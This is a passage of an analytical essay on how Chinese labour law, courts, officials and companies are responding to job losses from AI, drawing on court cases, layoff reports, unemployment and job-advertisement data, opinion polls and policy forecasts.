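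Article 40(3) requires only an attempt to renegotiate. Arbitrators and judges have gone further, telling firms to consider retraining and transfers first. A company that has tried neither will struggle to show that it could not keep the worker. The Hangzhou court also advised firms to cover extra commuting or housing costs if they have to move someone, according to Chen and Qin in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*.

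### Arbitrators and courts

Labour disputes in China go to arbitrators first, and a side that dislikes the result can then go to court. Liu won before an arbitration panel, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), although Scanlon describes the victory as a court ruling.

| Worker | Arbitrators | Courts | Money won |
|---|---|---|---|
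| Liu, map data collector, Beijing | For Liu | No ruling reported | 791,815 yuan |
| Zhou, AI quality supervisor, Hangzhou | For Zhou | Two courts, both for Zhou | About 260,000 yuan |
| Wei, graphic designer, Guangzhou | For the company | Two courts, both for Wei | 35,000 yuan, after 41,000 already paid |
| Kang, cashier, Yantai | For Kang | For Kang | 78,000 yuan, on top of severance |

Beijing's labour bureau published Liu's case as a model on 26 December 2025. Hangzhou's intermediate court published Zhou's on 28 April 2026, just before the May Day holiday. Fortune (2026) reported that the court added in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

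Model cases guide later decisions but are not binding as precedents are in American or British courts. A Beijing lawyer quoted in Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* expected Liu's case to serve as a reference in Beijing and perhaps to influence arbitrators elsewhere, especially in the north. Wei's arbitrators found for the company, so a worker who did not pursue the case beyond arbitration would have lost.

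Officials also chose which disputes to publish. Workers won all four published cases, which is good evidence of what officials want employers to believe but does not show how often workers win.

### What a dismissed worker gains

A worker dismissed legally under Article 40(3) is owed the standard severance of a month's pay per year of service. If the dismissal was illegal, Article 87 of the same law doubles the severance. Liu's award was unusually large because it covered about 15 and a half years of service. If the award was double severance, Liu earned around 25,500 yuan a month.

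The penalty is a weak deterrent when AI is cheap. Suppose an employee earns 10,000 yuan a month and AI can do the work for a tenth of that. After ten years' service, an illegal dismissal costs the company an extra 100,000 yuan, which it recovers in about 11 months. After two years, the extra cost is 20,000 yuan, which the company recovers in just over two months. The law therefore protects recent graduates far less than it protects long-serving staff.

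Many workers never file a claim, which further lowers the expected cost to employers. Stephen G. found Chinese internet users complaining that arbitration is tedious and that a record of it could put off future employers. The users also pointed out that a company that refuses to pay severance often risks little more than having to pay it later.

Zhou's experience is not encouraging either. In May 2026, after a dispute of more than a year, he told China Youth Daily that he still couldn't understand why the company had ended his contract. It is also unclear how much he gained by winning. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, but other reports say he won only about 260,000. He is unlikely to have spent a year in court to get less money, so the award may have come on top of an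 earlier payment, or somebody may have confused the offer with his claim. Huxiu's *In the AI Era, Afraid to Lay Off and Unwilling to Hire* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that he had also been without a new job for over a year.

Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its labour laws rigorously (*China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, Michigan Public, 2026). Local governments are in an awkward position because they are supposed to attract business as well as protect workers from it.

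Others are more optimistic. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says that people are far more willing to take legal action now that there is a case to cite, though a labour lawyer has an interest in saying so. Sheehan at first doubted that labour law could protect many people, but a friend in China said that workers often bring such claims and win. Both views could be right if most workers who bring a claim win but most dismissed workers never bring one.

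### Robotaxis in Wuhan

Taxi drivers in Wuhan had no legal claim against Baidu, the internet company whose robotaxis threatened their jobs, because it did not employ them. Baidu was introducing the robotaxis in the city under the name Apollo Go. In late June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter about drivers' falling incomes that accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. According to Sheehan, the robotaxis caused the argument, although the letter gave more space to the harm done by ride-hailing apps.

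A couple of weeks later, one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalker. The person was not seriously hurt, but by then robotaxis and "rice bowls" (livelihoods) were among the top subjects on Chinese social media.

Taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service. Scanlon reports that the authorities then stopped approving new Apollo Go vehicles and expansion into more cities for several months in the second half of 2024. The accident could explain some of the pause, since regulators might have wanted to check that the cars were safe. But several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the events in Wuhan had made officials take job losses from AI seriously.

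Sheehan also heard second-hand that drivers had gone on a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. Sheehan searched for a record of this and found none, but finds the story somewhat credible because the official reaction seems out of proportion to an online row. That is thin evidence, because the Party watches online anger closely and could have reacted to the row alone.

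The last-resort hypothesis predicts this pause, but a delay of a few months saves very few driving jobs. Officials would probably also have paused if they were happy for robotaxis to replace drivers eventually and just wanted people to calm down first.

### Delivery vehicles and private warnings

Food couriers may have gained a longer delay. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its millions of couriers. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this, and Meituan might have had commercial or technical reasons for going slowly. But delivery robots were spreading across the country by August 2026, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026).

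There is better evidence that couriers can influence policy. In September 2020 a magazine article about how delivery algorithms pushed couriers into breaking traffic rules caused outrage. In the summer of 2021 the government told the platforms to allow more time for deliveries and ensure that couriers earned at least the minimum wage. These rules improved the job without protecting it from automation, but they came after the same kind of public anger as in Wuhan.

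Officials have also put pressure on employers in private. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Semafor, China's largest employers warned a vice-premier in 2025 about what AI could do to their workforces, leaving the vice-premier "shaken". Beijing then told companies not to cut jobs because of AI. Sheehan had separately heard that He Lifeng, a vice-premier, was worried enough to commission a study, but calls this a rumour.

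### Quiet layoffs

Many companies seem to have responded by making their cuts harder to notice. In June 2026, nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising told Reuters about small or gradual cuts, according to The Daily Herald's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*. A senior manager at a large financial technology company said that private firms would have to put up with some inefficiency to avoid mass layoffs, which could have political consequences.

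The rules on mass layoffs give firms a reason to keep each round small. They apply when a company cuts at least 20 people or at least a tenth of its workforce. The company must explain the situation to its union or all its staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour office. Reuters says companies need government approval for cuts above 10 percent. According to a Huxiu commentary, the rule requires only a report, but in practice this works like an approval.

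A company with 1,000 employees could dismiss 19 of them without reaching either threshold. By doing this every month, it could shed 228 people in a year, unless the labour office treated the batches as a single layoff. The company would still need each person's agreement to leave or legal grounds for dismissal, so this works best with people who would rather take a payment than go to arbitration.

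Companies can also cut staff without dismissing them. When a fixed-term contract runs out, the employer can decline to renew it without having to prove a major change in circumstances. Contractors and agency staff often have their contracts with another firm, so the company that uses them can simply end their assignments. One contractor in Hangzhou, a 26-year-old also named Liu, told Reuters that her internet company began cutting contractors in March 2026, after it had ordered staff to use AI tools. She thought that people who had written out all their tasks for an AI agent "can basically be fired".

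The company was also hiring fewer graduates. Reduced hiring is the hardest method to regulate, because nobody has lost a job they could sue over. Huxiu describes managers who leave a vacancy open and have the rest of the team cover the work with AI for three months before considering a replacement. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division expected its AI-related cuts to come gradually, as people left, rather than in one large round of layoffs.

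Lü Guoquan, a senior official in the national trade union federation, has suggested that China could learn from foreign limits on replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in any one position. Depending on how officials wrote it, such a limit could cover dismissals and also unfilled vacancies, which existing law does not cover.

Officials have more influence over hiring at state firms, and some regions require at least half of these firms' new recruits to be recent graduates. These jobs may not last. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study in which subsidies to firms were linked with higher employment when the money arrived, but the gains reversed a year later. One internet user described a company that every year hires hundreds of graduates it doesn't need and loses most of them within a year through resignations or layoffs.

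Some firms are less discreet. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told AP that his boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. The number laid off was far above the threshold of 20, so the company should have consulted its staff and reported its plan, unless everyone it laid off agreed to leave. AP does not say which happened.

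Smaller cuts are easier to miss. The parent of a company that makes educational videos for children laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters. Wang Zhicheng, who kept his job, then resigned because of the layoffs and went on to make picture books, so he would not appear in any count of layoffs. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, still has work, including training an AI model to translate, but says translation pay has fallen by more than half.

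### Who can win a delay

These accounts come from a few people whom journalists found, so they can't show how common quiet layoffs are. Companies also had other reasons to cut staff in a weak economy, and some may prefer to blame AI because it makes them look modern. The courts suspected something similar when they found that employers still needed people with the skills of those they had dismissed.

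Even so, AI's effect on jobs is easier to see among taxi drivers than among office workers. Taxi drivers do the same job in the same city, and everyone could see the robotaxis taking their passengers. A programmer whose contract is not renewed may not know whether AI was the reason, or who else has lost a job. The October guidelines do little to change this, because they call for caution only in labour-intensive industries.

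Laid-off workers in the 1990s also did better when they could gather in a crowd, while those whose factories had quietly stopped paying them could wait years for help. The big difference is that officials in the 1990s gave firms quotas for cutting staff, whereas officials now warn firms against cutting jobs because of AI.

Job losses that officials haven't noticed don't show that Beijing tolerates them, because officials have made no decision about them. Fei's layoff is a slightly better test, because 160 people lost their jobs at once in the capital and AP mentions no attempt by officials to stop it. AP also mentions no protest, so the case doesn't show what officials would have done if the programmers had reacted as the drivers in Wuhan did.

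## Opinion surveys and labour-market data on AI in China

National statistics so far do not show mass displacement from quiet layoffs. The surveyed urban unemployment rate was 5.1 percent in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). It averaged 5.2 percent over the first ten months, the same as a year earlier.

This figure comes from a household survey, unlike the registered unemployment rate of the 1990s. Household surveys did pick up the layoffs of that decade, so a rise in unemployment on that scale would be visible now.

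AI could still have put several hundred thousand people out of work without changing the published unemployment rate, which is rounded to one-tenth of a percentage point, or about half a million people.

### Young people

Unemployment rates differ greatly by age. The August figures below come from Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), and the October figures come from TMTPost's *October 2026 Unemployment Rates by Age Group* (2026).

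| Age group | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24, excluding students | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 25–29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All urban | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The youth unemployment rate had become embarrassing by June 2023, when it reached 21.3 percent, and the National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing it. The bureau resumed in January 2024 with a new method that excludes students, and its first figure, for December 2023, was 14.9 percent. There is a reasonable case for excluding students, since one looking for weekend work is not in the same position as a jobless graduate, but the change means the two series can't be compared directly.

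In Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says that companies prefer freezing recruitment to dismissing staff, and that many of those who are laid off find new work quickly. If Zhang is right, this would explain why the overall unemployment rate is stable. Young people would be the group to watch, because hiring freezes should push up unemployment among those looking for their first job.

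Youth unemployment is very high, but it hasn't risen over the past year, even though AI spread quickly through Chinese firms. The rate was 18.9 percent in August 2026, equal to the record set in August 2025, and 17.2 percent in October, compared with 17.3 percent a year earlier. The previous data series also peaked in mid-2023, when few firms had done more than try out language models. Most youth unemployment therefore seems to have causes other than AI.

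The unemployment rate could understate the damage, because it leaves out graduates who stay at university or stop looking for work, and counts those who drive for a ride-hailing app as employed. *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives a think tank's forecast that 320 million people will be in flexible work this year, about 44 percent of the workforce and twice as many as in 2019. AI may be adding to this growth, though much of it has nothing to do with AI, since people also turned to ride-hailing after losing jobs in property and education. Liu, Zhang and Tian (2025), using data from an online recruitment platform, concluded that AI and flexible workers together can replace full-time staff on some simple tasks. If a company replaces a full-time editor with AI and a freelancer, the unemployment rate may not change.

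### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements are a better place to look for a hiring freeze. In the largest study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 752.6 million ads from China's five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They sorted the work described in the ads into 44,479 tasks and had a language model score each from 0 to 1 for how far language models could take it over. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Food-delivery riders score about 0.15, accountants 0.49 and Java programmers 0.64.

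They then compared each occupation's share of all ads in late 2023 with its share in early 2026. More exposed occupations lost share relative to less exposed ones, with a fitted slope of −1.33 on a logarithmic scale. Accountants score 0.34 higher on exposure than food-delivery riders, so an occupation as exposed as accounting would be expected to lose about 36 percent of its share relative to one as exposed as food delivery (e^(−1.33 × 0.34) ≈ 0.64).

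That is a large average difference, but individual occupations varied widely around it. The correlation was only −0.25, so exposure accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. The study also measures each occupation's share of ads rather than the number, because the platforms' coverage grew so much that raw counts would be misleading. An occupation can therefore lose share even while employers advertise more of its jobs.

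Chen and colleagues found hardly any sign that employers were removing tasks exposed to AI from the jobs they still advertised. Firms seem to be advertising for fewer accountants rather than changing the work of those they hire. This fits Zhang's account of a hiring freeze, but Chen and colleagues say an ordinary fall in demand would explain the pattern just as well as AI.

Smaller studies have found similar results. Li's *Large language models affecting jobs* (2025) cites a report by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin, which found that hiring fell between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most affected by language models. Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* reports that demand on Zhaopin fell by another 29 percent for editors, 23 percent for customer-service staff and 21 percent for visual designers in the year to early 2026. Demand for people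 with language-model skills rose by 73 percent, but probably from a much smaller base.

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI are less useful. More than a quarter of new online positions are highly exposed, according to a ShanghaiTech University report cited in Yicai Global's *AI restructures China's labor market but job disappearance is false proposition*. That share should not be applied to all 470 million or so urban workers, because online ads over-represent office jobs. Exposure also does not necessarily mean job loss, since AI may help an accountant do more work. The ShanghaiTech researchers expect pressure on jobs that require one to three years' experience, but no lasting unemployment crisis.

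### AI or a weak economy

China's property slump began in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and consumer spending has been weak since the pandemic. When sales fall, companies often cut advertising, design and recruitment first, all work that AI can partly do. Hiring for these jobs is therefore likely to fall whether or not AI is replacing anyone. Wu (2026), in *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, adds foreign wars and geopolitical tension to the causes of youth joblessness.

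Chen and colleagues tried to account for this by leaving out property, construction and information technology. The average exposure of advertised work to AI still fell. But the slump also hurt furniture makers, banks, advertising agencies and local governments, which all stayed in the data.

Their comparison also starts in late 2023, so it can't show whether exposed occupations were already in decline. An American study, *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), suggests that this matters. It found that white-collar occupations that consist mainly of producing work, rather than checking it, had grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. Anyone looking only at the most recent years could easily have blamed AI for the whole difference.

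*The Effect of Large Language Models on Labour Demand*, a study of listed Chinese companies, comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It compared hiring before and after Chinese language models appeared, and tested whether hiring changed more where exposure to AI was higher. It found that companies shifted towards occupations that AI complements and asked for better degrees and more experience. This method controls for anything that affected all jobs equally, but a slump that hit exposed jobs harder could still skew the results. Employers also tend to ask for better qualifications and more experience when applicants are plentiful.

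Evidence on job applicants suggests that AI isn't the main cause of overqualification in China. Zhang and colleagues, who describe overqualification as a growing problem, studied 1.62 million likely matches between applicants and jobs on Zhaopin from 2021 to mid-2025. Nearly 60 percent of the applicants had more education than their matched job required. But a related paper, which Gan summarises, found that after ChatGPT's release this kind of mismatch fell in occupations more exposed to AI, whereas one would expect it to rise if AI were the main cause. The same paper found that applicants for exposed jobs were getting fewer positive replies, so AI may be making those jobs harder to get while improving the match for people who do get them.

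In *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) estimated that wages were 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for each additional 1,000 AI job ads in a city, mainly because women earned more. But the wage data end in 2022, before most firms had access to generative AI.

These job losses may have more than one cause. A company might have kept its designers if sales had been good or if AI couldn't do their work, in which case both the slump and AI caused the loss. The SOE jobs cut in the 1990s mostly didn't come back, even when growth reached 14 percent. If hiring of editors and designers similarly stays low through a strong recovery, that will be much better evidence of displacement by AI than anything available now.

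### Enthusiasm and the "last bus"

In polls, the Chinese public seems happy about AI. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see more benefit than harm in it, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. In a 2025 survey by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, 73 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI at work and 88 percent used it intentionally. The American figures were 52 and 48 percent.

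People are much gloomier about jobs. Every quarter the central bank surveys 20,000 depositors in 50 cities, and in 2024 and 2025 roughly half of them described the employment situation as difficult or hard to judge. The survey has no question about AI, so it can't show how much of this pessimism AI has caused.

In the Asterisk essay, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, tries to explain how people can welcome AI and worry about work at the same time. In Qian's account, much of what looks like enthusiasm is fear of being left behind, because people learned from the layoffs of the 1990s that nobody would rescue them if they failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which each new opportunity looks like the final one. Learning English seemed like that opportunity around 2000, and coding did in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than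 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

Some evidence fits. Qian cites findings that 95 percent of Chinese respondents are willing to accept AI and 49 percent think it will replace jobs. If both figures come from the same people, at least 44 percent hold both views. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) quotes Fei Zhaojun, the programmer laid off in Beijing, as saying that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". But holding both views doesn't prove that one causes the other, and Fei had just lost a job.

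The usual poll questions can't distinguish enthusiasm about AI from fear, because enthusiastic and frightened people would give the same answers. Better questions would present a situation in which workers weren't competing with each other.

| Question | Enthusiast | Person afraid of being left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more good than harm? | Yes | Probably yes |
| Do you use AI at work? | Yes | Yes |
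| Would you still use it if it made no difference to your job prospects? | Yes | Probably not |
| Should AI spread more slowly, if everyone had to slow down together? | No | Yes |

The last question is probably the best of these. A person who fears being left behind feels unable to slow down alone but would be relieved if everybody did. Some enthusiasts might also prefer a slower pace for other reasons, such as safety, so a pollster would need to ask why.

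Even clear survey evidence of fear wouldn't show that it came from the 1990s. Fear that came from the layoffs should be stronger in the north-east and among people whose parents lost state jobs. Results from other countries are also a problem for Qian's explanation. In the 2025 AI Index, 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais saw more benefit than harm in AI, close to China's 83 percent, and neither country had anything like the SOE layoffs. A simpler explanation for the optimism in all three countries is rapid growth, during which new technology arrived along with higher incomes. The memory of the layoffs could still add anxiety in China.

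Qian also describes people in Liaoning who blamed those left behind for their own failure. That attitude would make mass protest less likely, and so would help Beijing manage job losses from AI. But the workers who marched in Liaoyang, in the same province, blamed their managers and city leaders. People who believe that effort will protect them may stop believing it if they learn the new tools and still can't find work.

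### Policy insiders

The views of officials and their advisers matter more for predicting policy, but they are even harder to measure. The best-known evidence comes from Sheehan's two panels, whose participants inform government regulation and company policy. Jobs rose from sixth of seven risks in the first panel to second in the 2026 panel, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

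With about 12 people in each panel, one person who moves jobs from last place to first changes the average rank by only half a place. One person's change of mind therefore couldn't have produced the 2026 result, because the top two ranked well ahead of the rest. If the panels had different members, that could explain the result. Participants may also say what they think is expected of them, and jobs had become a safer subject by 2026 because official documents were discussing them.

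Other evidence suggests that the change was real. An article quoted by Geopolitechs in early 2026 called AI's effect on employment "real and substantial", and Cai Fang warned that the effects visible so far might be only the beginning. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes Chinese economists who fear that AI will deepen the country's economic imbalances. This evidence does not show how many job losses the leaders would accept.

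Concern about jobs rose sharply between 2024 and 2026 while the overall unemployment rate barely moved, so the insiders can't have been reacting to a large rise in joblessness. They were probably worried about future losses, or about the public's fear of them. In the 1990s, millions had already lost their jobs before the Party openly discussed layoffs. Beijing has started preparing much earlier this time, which gives it a better chance of slowing the losses, but it is acting on forecasts that could be wrong.

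## Forecasts of deployment speed and of competition with the United States

Some analysts expect fear of unrest to slow China's use of AI, while others expect Beijing to press ahead and deal with the job losses when they come. Which forecast is right also matters abroad because, as Scanlon notes, people in Washington often assume that China can spread AI through its economy without the arguments that delay adoption in a democracy.

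### Fear of unrest as a brake

Scanlon doubts that assumption, because the Party's fear of unrest gives workers who complain some influence over officials. As evidence that officials listen, Scanlon cites field experiments in which local governments answered 36 percent of queries in China and 22 percent in the United States. But answering a query takes little effort, while blocking an AI project can cost a city investment and tax revenue. Scanlon also writes that whether all this slows adoption "remains to be seen".

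In a 2026 column for The Korea Times, Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues that Beijing might restrict AI instead of paying the people it displaces. He argues that workers accept new machines more readily when the state can promise that losing a job won't make them destitute. China's public social spending is about 10 percent of GDP, less than half the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Frey contrasts this with England's Old Poor Law, which required parishes to support people out of work. Counties that spent more on relief had fewer riots as industry grew.

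But China's safety net was even thinner in 1998, and the Party went ahead with mass layoffs anyway. Frey would answer that repression is easier to sustain when a government can also offer a better future, as South Korea and Taiwan did with factory jobs. Yet most of China's export boom came after 2001, when the main phase of layoffs was nearly over, so the leaders who ordered the cuts couldn't have counted on it.

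Frey also treats the suspension of new robotaxi licences in spring 2026 as a sign that Beijing is holding AI back. The Economist's *(Robots) serve the people* (2026) attributes the suspension to a failure in March, when dozens of Baidu's robotaxis froze in the streets of Wuhan and stranded their passengers. A government with no interest in drivers' jobs would probably have suspended licences as well. The same article has better evidence of political fear. After the drivers' protests of 2024, city officials told Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures, though this didn't take any cars off the road.

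China could also be slow to adopt AI because its wages are low. The average office worker there earns 93,190 yuan ($13,700) a year, according to The Wire China (2026). If an AI service cost $5,000 a year and did half of one office worker's job, a Chinese employer would save $6,850 in wages and come out $1,850 ahead, while an American employer paying $60,000 would come out $25,000 ahead. If the price fell to $500, both would have a good reason to buy it. Stephen G. cites a Chinese clothing manufacturer that leaves automated equipment idle because it costs too much to get running. A slow rollout would be evidence of job protection only if costs like these didn't explain it.

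### Adoption first, protection later

Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, gave the opposing forecast in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* in March 2026. She says that the government "for now" appears to put AI adoption ahead of dealing with possible job losses in advance, and that it has left itself room to respond later. China had just set its lowest growth target since the 1990s, and about 300 million people are due to retire in the next decade, so its leaders have strong reasons to want more output from fewer workers.

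The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke agrees about the motive. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't* that Beijing is trying to avert a political problem, not slow AI down.

The market for short dramas, watched in brief episodes on phones, fits this forecast well. Chan and Fu report that the number of live-action series fell by about 75 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier as producers turned to generative AI. One 22-year-old producer, quoted in Newswav's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption*, said her production department had 30 to 40 people before the change, and that the company then cut each group to about ten. Officials do not appear to have stepped in. Film crews work for many small companies and, like the tutors of 2021, would find it hard to organise.

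Since March, Beijing has added job protections without lowering its adoption targets, so Shujing He's ranking still looks right. Her forecast that officials can respond later is riskier. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects automation to push down wages and raise youth unemployment, and thinks people could not cope without some kind of universal basic income. If Garcia-Herrero is right, a late response would have to be much bigger than anything Beijing has considered.

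Scanlon and Shujing He disagree less than it seems, because leaders can put adoption first and still hold back robotaxis in a city where many drivers are angry. In Qingdao, a port in Shandong province, the company Neolix runs about 1,200 driverless delivery vans, and provincial officials want as many as 15,000 of them across Shandong by the end of 2027. A Neolix executive says the city isn't worried about unemployment. The vans deliver goods such as meat from markets to restaurants. People in their sixties often do this work on unstable three-wheelers, and few young people want to take over from them.

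Officials have more reason to worry about the 22 million platform workers who drive passengers and deliver parcels. Many are young or took up this work after losing another job, and they have been better at organising protests. The evidence so far fits a forecast that AI deployment will slow where it threatens workers like these and continue at full speed almost everywhere else.

### Buying time, or refusing to fall behind

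Sheehan expects the authorities to use obstacles to layoffs to gain time, and raises the possibility that Chinese firms can now afford to keep workers they don't need. Twenty-five years ago a Chinese factory had hundreds of foreign competitors and couldn't keep paying such workers. Now that China dominates many supply chains, its exporters may be under less pressure.

But Chinese firms also compete with one another. BYD, the electric-car maker, cut 100,000 jobs in 2025, a tenth of its workforce, during a year of price wars in the industry. China's strength in electric cars did not protect those jobs, although nobody has blamed AI for the cuts. A rule that bound every firm equally would help, because no firm could undercut its rivals by dismissing people, but firms can easily get around such rules by laying people off quietly. China's dominance in manufacturing also does little to protect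 the jobs of bank clerks or scriptwriters.

Obstacles to layoffs can also hurt people looking for work. Thorbecke warns that companies may hesitate to create jobs they can't easily cut. If Beijing delays the layoff of a 40-year-old programmer, a 22-year-old graduate could then find it harder to get hired.

A harsher forecast based on the 1990s is that China's leaders will again accept heavy job losses because they fear falling behind the United States. In the Asterisk essay, Qian quotes the economist Nie Huihua, who compares the reform of state-owned enterprises to major surgery that the patient would have died without.

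But laying off surplus workers at state-owned enterprises dealt directly with the danger, because their wages were a large part of the costs the firms could not afford, whereas laying off couriers would not give China better chips or stronger models. The argument from the 1990s therefore applies only to job losses that would help China keep up with the United States.

### Building models and putting them to work

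The United States and China compete both to build stronger models and to deploy them. Building models takes chips, electricity and relatively few researchers, while deployment happens in millions of firms. Job protection mainly affects deployment, because a model still in training has not replaced any workers. A Chinese court can make a company compensate a cashier replaced by AI, but labour law does not stop a laboratory from training a model that could do the cashier's work.

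Job protection could still reduce AI developers' revenue. An employer might pay almost 93,190 yuan a year for AI that fully replaced an average office worker. If the employer had to keep that worker for another year, the AI would save no wages that year and would be worth only the extra output it made possible. Developers would then have to lower their prices or accept fewer sales.

They could also lose data. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, about the size of Baidu's in Wuhan, records far less traffic than a fleet of 10,000. The loss matters a good deal for vehicles and robots, which have to learn from the physical world, but much less for language models.

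Protecting jobs could also limit investment in AI. China's big internet companies fund much of their AI work with money from their other businesses. The Reuters columnist Ka Sing Chan writes in *China's job-first policy risks blunting AI gains* that Alibaba's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 84 percent in a recent quarter because of its spending on AI. A company in that position would find it harder to keep surplus staff while training larger models.

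Chan's other example is the retailer JD.com. Its chair, Richard Liu, has promised to do everything possible to protect its 900,000 workers from automation, although he boasted last year that robots had replaced 90 percent of the people at a sorting centre in Beijing. Chan notes that JD.com's revenue per employee has fallen since 2021. The company's move into food delivery, which needs many couriers, could explain some of that fall.

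Slower deployment might even help developers in one respect, because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and a laboratory with fewer customers to serve could use more of its chips for research and for training new models. The overall effect of job protection on Chinese models is therefore uncertain, and probably small as long as the restrictions cover only drivers, couriers and factory workers.

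A rule aimed at developers would matter more. In a draft published in April 2026, a cyber-security watchdog told them not to apply AI "with the goal of replacing human employment". Most companies could get around this by calling their product an assistant. Some people in the industry are more candid. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference in November 2025 that replacing most human jobs could be the mark of AI's success, and called on companies to warn the public which jobs would go first.

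### Divided interests inside the state

No single agency in Beijing has to choose between jobs and AI. Sheehan reports that top leaders made the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, the coordinator of AI policy in 2023 or 2024. Until then, the internet regulator had issued most of the important rules, and the leaders wanted policy to give more weight to growth. It is unclear whether the NDRC coordinates policy itself or leads a small committee of agencies.

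Putting the NDRC in charge was probably good for AI companies, but the agency also has to worry about employment. According to Sheehan, the NDRC and the internet regulator may have swapped roles. The regulator, which used to be the strict one, has become more accommodating, while the NDRC is said to be increasingly worried about jobs.

Much of the evidence for that anxiety is rumour. Sheehan has heard of no results from the study reportedly commissioned by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who ran the NDRC until 2023. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, mentions a rumour that the NDRC was commissioning a large study of AI and the labour market. Both accounts may come from the same rumour, since Singer and Sheehan both work at the Carnegie Endowment. The vice-premier reportedly "shaken" by employers' warnings could be someone other than He Lifeng, because China has four vice-premiers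 and Semafor does not say which one it was.

Researchers at the NDRC's think tanks have spoken more openly. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, of the State Information Center, warned that widespread layoffs could cause unrest, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025). He also mentioned a "robot tax" that would pass some of companies' gains to disadvantaged workers. Wei Qijia, of the same centre, proposed in October 2026 that the state regulate job losses that bring no benefit to society, Yicai Global reports. Wei also warned against exaggerating AI's effect on employment. The NDRC has adopted neither proposal.

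The labour ministry has the clearest interest in protecting jobs, but it has little say over investment in AI. According to the Wall Street Journal report, which Chan also cites, it issued the warning against AI job cuts and aimed it particularly at technology companies with young workforces. Its minister, Wang Xiaoping, has publicly promised to use AI to create jobs for this year's 12.7 million graduates.

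Local governments face the conflict most directly. They compete for AI companies, and Singer expects some of that competition to be wasteful, with cities backing the same industries. Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics told The Wire China that local leaders also have to keep unemployment steady, so they press large firms and SOEs not to lay people off. In Shandong, a court ruled for a cashier whose employer had blamed an automated system for her dismissal, while provincial officials were planning for thousands of driverless vans.

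Many of these governments are short of money. Stephen G. reports that some local civil servants used to be told to expect at least six months' wages a year, perhaps eight, and are now told to expect three, perhaps six. A city that can't pay its own staff will struggle to support displaced workers. Its leaders can spend less by welcoming an AI company and then asking other employers to keep their workers, since those employers bear the cost.

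### If Beijing slows AI in labour-intensive work

A slowdown limited to labour-intensive work looks most likely, because it is closest to the October guidelines and to what officials have done about robotaxis. It would reduce China's productivity, but not by much. The 22 million platform drivers and couriers make up about 3 percent of the workforce. If all the protected industries together produce a tenth of GDP, and AI would have raised their output by 20 percent by 2030, keeping AI out completely would leave GDP 2 percent lower that year, about five months of growth at the present rate.

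Exports would suffer mainly in clothing and other light industries, where automation might have helped Chinese factories compete with lower-wage countries. Factories in other industries could keep automating. Chinese factories had more than two million robots in 2024, according to *China Wants A.I. to Flourish, but Not at the Expense of Jobs*.

Protecting couriers would have little effect on the armed forces because it does not limit military AI. They might be slightly worse off if smaller civilian fleets meant fewer orders for sensors and navigation software that also suit military vehicles.

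Some Americans could see such a slowdown as a chance to extend their lead by deploying AI faster. Others could argue that if China can restrain AI to protect workers, the United States can regulate it without losing the race. Thorbecke already dismisses as "tired" the claim that regulating big technology companies hands a win to Beijing.

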